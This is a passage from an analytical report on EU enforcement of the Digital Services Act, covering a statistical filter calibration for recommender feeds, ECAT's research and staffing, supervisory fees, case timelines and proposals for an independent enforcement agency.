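1. Choose a limit α on the average share of unwanted items, say 5%.
2. Take n users whose feedback is already known, and a filter with an adjustable strictness λ. A stricter filter must never increase the share of unwanted items.
3. For each setting of λ, work out R(λ), the average share of unwanted items that these users would have seen.
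4. Pick the least strict setting for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra term 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin for small samples. With 99 users and a limit of 5%, the average among those users must be about 4.0% or lower. With 999 users, 4.9% is enough. If the next user is statistically like the earlier ones, meaning that all of them could have come in any order, the expected share of unwanted items for that user is at most 5%. The proof makes no assumption about how the recommender system works, so a company could add such a filter to an existing system.

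This matters for the DSA because the Commission says that the effect of TikTok's "not interested" button wears off. A published method with a mathematical guarantee would make it harder for a company to argue that nothing better is possible. But the guarantee is an average over users. A feed could meet a 5% limit overall while a few people get far more than 5%, and they may be the ones a regulator worries about most. The guarantee can also fail if users' tastes change after the calibration. And the method limits what people reject, which isn't always what harms them. For example, someone with an eating disorder may never tap "no" on a video about extreme dieting.

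Other work is more preliminary or less directly about platforms. At the same conference, ECAT staff presented a plan to analyse the images and sound of videos that platforms recommend to children. This could be useful because labels and titles may not reveal a frightening picture or a frantic soundtrack, but the work was still at the planning stage in September 2025. According to ECAT, the JRC has also compared how the media in different countries cover bans on mobile phones in schools. The comparison can show how journalists frame the debate, but not whether the bans work.

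### Researchers' access to data

Most outside researchers have access to much less data than the Commission does. Article 40 of the DSA is meant to narrow this gap. It lets vetted researchers apply for platforms' internal data, and it lets researchers who study systemic risks get public data, such as posts and reaction counts, in a form they can analyse in bulk. Public data can show how widely a false claim about vaccines spread, but a researcher would usually need internal data to find out whether the recommender system was responsible.

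ECAT has helped with the rules for vetted researchers and publicised a report on the tools platforms offer for access to public data. Its staff also speak about data access at conferences.

The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in October 2025. This brought the number of platforms with findings on researchers' access to data to four (TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X), according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The findings against Meta also covered how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

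The case against X has gone furthest. X was fined in December 2025 partly over researchers' access to data, and its action plan promises to improve that access. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) calls the approved measures "an important step" that will help researchers to monitor the platform's systemic risks. AliExpress had already promised better access to public data in its 2025 commitments. Neither promise shows how many researchers have since received data they could use.

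Access also affects the quality of risk assessments, because outsiders can only correct a company's account if they can see enough of the evidence. Complaints from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, contributed to the Temu case. Consumer groups can buy a toy and test it without the company's help, but they have no equivalent way to examine a recommender system's internal records.

### The research workshops

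ECAT's yearly workshop in Seville brings some of these outsiders together with officials. The 2025 meeting was about risks to the mental and physical health of children and young people. Panels discussed social media addiction, eating disorders and self-harm, and the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist communities. Local school pupils presented a survey of their classmates and named cyberbullying and addiction as the most common problems, according to ECAT (2025). The pupils suggested removing the profit motive for addictive features. Their survey asked young people directly, but it covered only one international school in Seville, so it is weak evidence about European teenagers in general.

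The book of abstracts, by Sundorph, Punie and Pena Fernandez (2026), came out the following May. ECAT had picked 14 of the 52 submissions it received. They covered subjects such as the effect of social media on sleep, how to follow the same young people over several years, and how to categorise harms, according to ECAT's *Major platforms, minor users* (2026). Studies that follow people over time are particularly valuable because they can show whether heavy use came before or after low mood. Speakers also called for better age verification, stronger moderation and more data.

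The book is a useful guide to what researchers are working on. It is weaker as evidence, because abstracts leave little room for methods and because ECAT's staff chose the contributions. The workshop was about risks to minors, so the wide range of such risks in the abstracts is unsurprising.

### Generative AI and ChatGPT

The 2025 workshop had a keynote on AI chatbots. ECAT then made generative AI the main subject of the next workshop, scheduled for 25 November 2026 with about 90 people and at most 15 outside contributions. In its call for papers, ECAT (2026) asked how generative AI might create, worsen or reduce systemic risks such as addiction and exposure to illegal content. It also asked how using generative AI to personalise recommendations affects the risks of a recommender system. Submissions could deal with services outside the DSA's strictest rules, and with other laws such as the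 AI Act. ECAT gave priority to work that used data available under the DSA, including through Article 40.

The deadline for submissions was 17 August. That month the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which made the subject a practical one for DSA enforcement. According to Kitson, the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid because it can answer a question directly or search the internet first. Its developer, OpenAI, has four months to comply, so its first risk assessment is due around the end of 2026.

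Some existing methods will carry over. An investigator can still create test accounts with different ages and ask the same questions from each one. On a video platform, the investigator can count how often the same video turns up, but ChatGPT may word its answer differently every time. Someone has to decide which answers are harmful, either by reading them or by training software to classify them. Harm may also build up over a long conversation in which no single answer looks bad.

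Little is known about how young people use these services for personal matters. The JRC is now studying how adolescents and young people across the EU use chatbots for emotional support and life advice, and how much they trust chatbots. The findings could help the Commission judge whether OpenAI has taken the right risks seriously. They will not show how ChatGPT responds to distressed adolescents, so the Commission would have to test that separately or establish it from OpenAI's own data.

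## Capacity and independence in outside assessments

ChatGPT is a large addition to the services the Commission supervises, and critics already doubted that the Commission could cope with the others. They judge it on capacity and independence. Capacity means the staff, money and technical skill to investigate companies of this size. The Commission is independent if neither governments nor the companies can influence which cases it opens, what it finds or when it decides. A supervisor can have one without the other. For example, a well-funded team may produce a sound test for a case that a politician then delays.

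### The supervisory fee

The very large platforms pay for their own supervision through an annual fee, which the Commission bases on its estimate of the following year's costs. The fee is proportional to a company's number of EU users and cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (Mariniello, 2026), a policy brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Although the companies cannot choose their supervisor, they do choose the auditors for their yearly audits, which they also pay for.

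By March 2026 there were eleven court cases contesting the fee, up from five a year earlier, brought by the owners of Facebook, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. All the companies had still paid the latest fee on time, so the litigation had not yet interrupted the funding.

The figures below come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the European Commission's yearly report, *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks*.

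| Fee-funded supervision | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast spending | €45.2 million | €58.2 million |
| Actual spending | €45.8 million | €42.6 million |
| Staff time (full-time equivalents) | about 81 | about 138 |
| Service contracts for technical and other support | €13.9 million | €3.5 million |
| ECAT | €7 million | €1 million |

The staff figures measure the working time that Commission staff spent on fee-funded tasks, not ECAT's headcount. They include lawyers and policy officers as well as data scientists. ECAT's cost appears separately, under operational spending, so the figures probably exclude its staff. Most of the increase came from contract agents, who cost the Commission about half as much as officials.

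The 2026 report gives no reason for the fall in the amount listed for ECAT. Both reports describe the money in the same words, as payment for technical and scientific support in investigations and enforcement policies. The Commission moved the item from one budget heading to another, but that would not change the amount. Timing could plausibly explain the fall, because a payment booked in 2024 could have covered later work. The JRC may also have paid more from its own budget, or the Commission may have asked ECAT for less.

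ECAT still had 37 staff in May 2025, so the fall does not mean that it shrank by six-sevenths. A contract agent cost the Commission about €127,000 on average in 2025, and €1 million would pay for only eight. Most of ECAT's staff must therefore have been paid for in some other way, which makes the fee a poor measure of the unit's size. The fee could still be a fair measure of how much investigative work the Commission bought from ECAT that year, and that reading would be more worrying.

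In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast, so lack of money was not its main problem. About half of the difference was in staff costs, because the 80 people it recruited arrived later than planned. Recruitment had also been slow the year before. In April 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* that 127 people were working on the DSA and that the Commission wanted 200 by the end of the year. The 127 is a count of people, so it is not directly comparable with the 138 full-time equivalents.

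Mariniello offers a rough staffing benchmark. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) expects to employ slightly more than 400 people to supervise 40 financial groups. At the same ratio, a DSA supervisor would have 200 to 250 staff. The Commission had well under that number in 2025, although an independent agency would also need managers and administrators whom the Commission already has elsewhere.

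### Is enforcement too slow?

The European Commission's public log of enforcement, together with its December findings against Meta, gives these dates for the three cases that have ended in fines and two that have not:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (checkmarks, advertising archive, data access) | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 |
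| Temu (risk assessment) | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 |
| AliExpress (illegal products) | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 |
| TikTok ("For You" feed) | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | none so far |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | none so far |

The Commission reports 19 proceedings by the end of 2025, but its other figures add up to 14. Its previous report gave ten by the end of 2024, and it says it opened four more in 2025. The log also shows 14, if Facebook and Instagram are counted separately. The Commission may be counting some multi-part cases differently, but it does not explain the gap. In 2026 it opened four more proceedings, against X (over Grok and its recommender systems), Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com.

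By November 2025, the Commission had still not issued a fine under the DSA. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, wrote in *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) that "What's taking so long?" was the question on everybody's minds. It pointed to the complexity of the legal framework and considered the role of geopolitics. The Commission issued its first fine nine days later. Newman and Brandstätter's *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (2026) reports that the Commission had issued 13 preliminary findings by June 2026, and that a senior official said it was planning enforcement actions every month.

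The Commission says in its defence that it first had to build up expertise, a point officials made when they presented the TikTok findings. This is reasonable in TikTok's case, because nobody had a standard method for testing a feed for rabbit holes.

Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for the delay in the X case. The Commission took seven months to reach preliminary findings against X and another 17 to impose the fine, so most of the delay came after investigators had gathered enough evidence to state the suspected breach. The subjects were also among the easier ones to investigate, since an official can see how X sells checkmarks without testing an algorithm. Giving X the chance to reply took some of the time, and the Commission's lawyers had reason to be careful with the first decision under a new law. Political caution is another possible cause, but the dates alone are not enough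 to establish it.

The Temu case took 19 months, which suggests that the Commission can move faster when the evidence is simple. After fining Temu, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against it in November 2026, this time over its measures against illegal products (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. If that is right, users saw scam advertisements for years while Meta filed reports and the Commission investigated.

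### The argument for a separate agency

More staff would not protect the Commission from political pressure. Mariniello therefore proposes an independent EU agency to enforce the DSA. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen propose a larger agency that would also enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates competition on the biggest platforms, and parts of the AI Act and data law. Zenner works for Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is a democracy and technology analyst. Both write in a personal capacity.

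Both papers begin from the claim that the Commission has become a political body with too many conflicting jobs. It proposes laws, enforces them and negotiates trade deals, sometimes with the government of the country where a suspect company is based. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, describe a Commission torn between enforcing its rules and courting those governments. In November 2025 the US demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. The evidence of pressure is strong, but the best examples of the Commission giving way come from outside the DSA. They include a digital tax it shelved in 2021 and DMA decisions it delayed in 2025 after US tariff threats.

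Mariniello also argues that pressure distorts enforcement, citing research on American banks which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to act against banks that lobbied them. Banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also affect enforcement, and a platform regulator may behave differently from a bank regulator. Mariniello concedes that there is "as yet no evidence" that the Commission has enforced the DSA incorrectly, so the argument rests on a risk rather than a known failure. But Mariniello fairly points out that inaction is hard to detect. Outsiders cannot easily show that the Commission should have opened a case, because the necessary information is confidential.

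Mariniello worries that the Commission might instead punish foreign companies too harshly to help European ones, and that the vagueness of "systemic risk" would make this easier.

An agency would then have to resist pressure better than the Commission does. A study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries found that the more independent ones had a better reputation for quality. Some studies of other regulators also found a benefit, while others found no significant effect. The benefit disappears if the government keeps some control, even if the regulator is independent on paper. Mariniello would therefore give the agency's leaders fixed terms and let the Council dismiss them only for serious reasons, as at AMLA.

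Mariniello also uses a simple game between the EU and the US to explain why independence might discourage threats. In a version with invented numbers, enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the US's by 2, while a trade war lowers the EU's by 5 and the US's by 4. If the US is certain to retaliate, the EU gets 3 − 5 = −2 by enforcing the law and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. If an agency will enforce the law whatever politicians want, the US gets −2 by accepting this and −2 − 4 = −6 by retaliating, so retaliation only leaves it worse off.

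However, the threat in the first half of the game works only if the US is willing to hurt itself. A government like that might retaliate against an independent agency too, leaving the EU with a payoff of −2 and no way to back down. Mariniello answers that the US could not keep this up for long. In January 2026 the US threatened the UK after Ofcom, a regulator that the British government does not control, opened an investigation into X. So independence does not prevent threats, and it is too early to say whether it deters the US from acting on them.

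EU law also limits the powers the agency could hold. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's top court ruled that the Commission could not hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. The court relaxed this in 2014, allowing an agency some discretion if the law sets clear conditions and judges can review its decisions. AMLA, which can fine banks, shows how far EU lawmakers now think they can go. But deciding whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" requires more judgement than many technical tasks. Mariniello would let the Commission keep the power to designate platforms and set broad principles, while the agency chose the metrics, investigated and imposed fines. Those roles may be hard to separate. For example, setting a limit on how many similar videos a feed may show a teenager involves both choosing a metric and making policy.

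Finally, the benefits have to justify the disruption. Mariniello expects the change to take three or four years, and the Commission would lose staff whose experience with cases helps it write better laws. Mariniello considers this loss small for the DSA, whose obligations are unlikely to change soon, but too large for the DMA and the AI Act. Zenner and Koomen reply that those two laws will have stabilised by the time their agency opens. They would convert HaDEA, the agency that manages EU health and digital programmes, into theirs during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. It would need 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission. They expect resistance from the Commission, from national regulators that would lose cases and from governments that want to limit EU spending.

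The case for a separate agency is plausible but incomplete. The strongest argument for one is the conflict between trade negotiations and law enforcement, which better staffing inside the Commission would not remove.

### Charges of censorship and bias against American firms

Critics in Washington object to the enforcement of the DSA, whoever carries it out. Brendan Carr, who chairs the US communications regulator, called the DSA "an attack on free speech" in 2025, according to Kroet. That July, the staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the EU of compelling global censorship. In December, the US government imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promised to open the platforms' "black box". Some Europeans share the concern about speech. In January 2026, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed his country's law implementing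 the DSA, warning of "administrative censorship".

The claim that the Commission singles out American companies is weak. Virkkunen told Euronews that the same rules apply to European, American and Chinese companies, and the enforcement log supports this. Three of the 12 companies that have faced formal proceedings are American (X, Meta and Snap), or four counting Booking.com, a Dutch company with an American parent. X's fine makes up about 14% of the €870 million that the Commission has imposed under the DSA. A critic could instead argue that the Commission has been tougher on Chinese marketplaces because it fears Washington, but three fines for different breaches are too few to support either view.

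On the censorship charge, none of the three fines punished a company for leaving lawful opinions online. They concerned transparency, illegal products and risk assessment. But the DSA also covers risks to civic discourse, and the TikTok case concerns how often the feed repeats legal videos. Even if TikTok removes nothing, showing people lawful material less often affects what speech reaches an audience, so critics can legitimately question how far the Commission may go.

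### What the proposals would mean for ECAT

If enforcement stays with the Commission, ECAT will keep its access to the JRC's wider expertise and to the officials who write the rules. Political pressure could affect which questions DG CONNECT asks and whether a result leads to a decision, even if it doesn't change ECAT's measurements. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because the methods and most of the casework are secret.

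Both proposals for an agency would move ECAT's expertise into the new body. Mariniello suggests forming the agency from the Commission's DSA unit and ECAT, and calls ECAT "an ideal knowledge base" for technical enforcement. The EU set up its chemicals agency in a similar way, by moving JRC experts to Finland. But ECAT also does research and advises on the AI Act, so an agency limited to the DSA would have to take on unrelated work or split the team. The move would not help ECAT if the agency had as much trouble recruiting as the Commission does.

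Zenner and Koomen warn that regulators without their own technical staff depend on outside experts, who may have undisclosed ties to the companies under investigation. ECAT can reduce that dependence wherever it is housed, although the Commission still buys some outside help.

If the EU stopped enforcing the rules on systemic risk, as the American critics want, most of ECAT's tests of recommender systems would lose their legal purpose, though its research could continue. While enforcement continues, ECAT could help answer the charge of bias by running the same tests on comparable platforms from different countries and publishing its methods once the cases are over.

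Neither Mariniello nor Zenner and Koomen assess the quality of ECAT's work or examine a test it has run, though they treat its expertise as an asset. Fabbri's earlier criticism concerned the unclear division of labour with DG CONNECT, not the quality of ECAT's work. A proper assessment would require knowing how many requests ECAT receives, how long it takes to answer them, how often its evidence supports a finding, and whether that evidence holds up against a company's reply and a challenge in court. It would also require knowing whether officials have ever ignored or delayed a result that was politically inconvenient.

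The Commission's review of the DSA offers a chance to ask for this information. According to its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, the Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 that runs until 22 January 2027, and it aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The announced topics include which services the law covers, how it interacts with other laws, and its rules on complaints and codes of conduct. They do not include ECAT or the Commission's capacity to enforce the law. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether an existing or new EU body should enforce the DSA, but the final law did not require such an assessment. The AI Act requires such an assessment for its own enforcement by August 2029.
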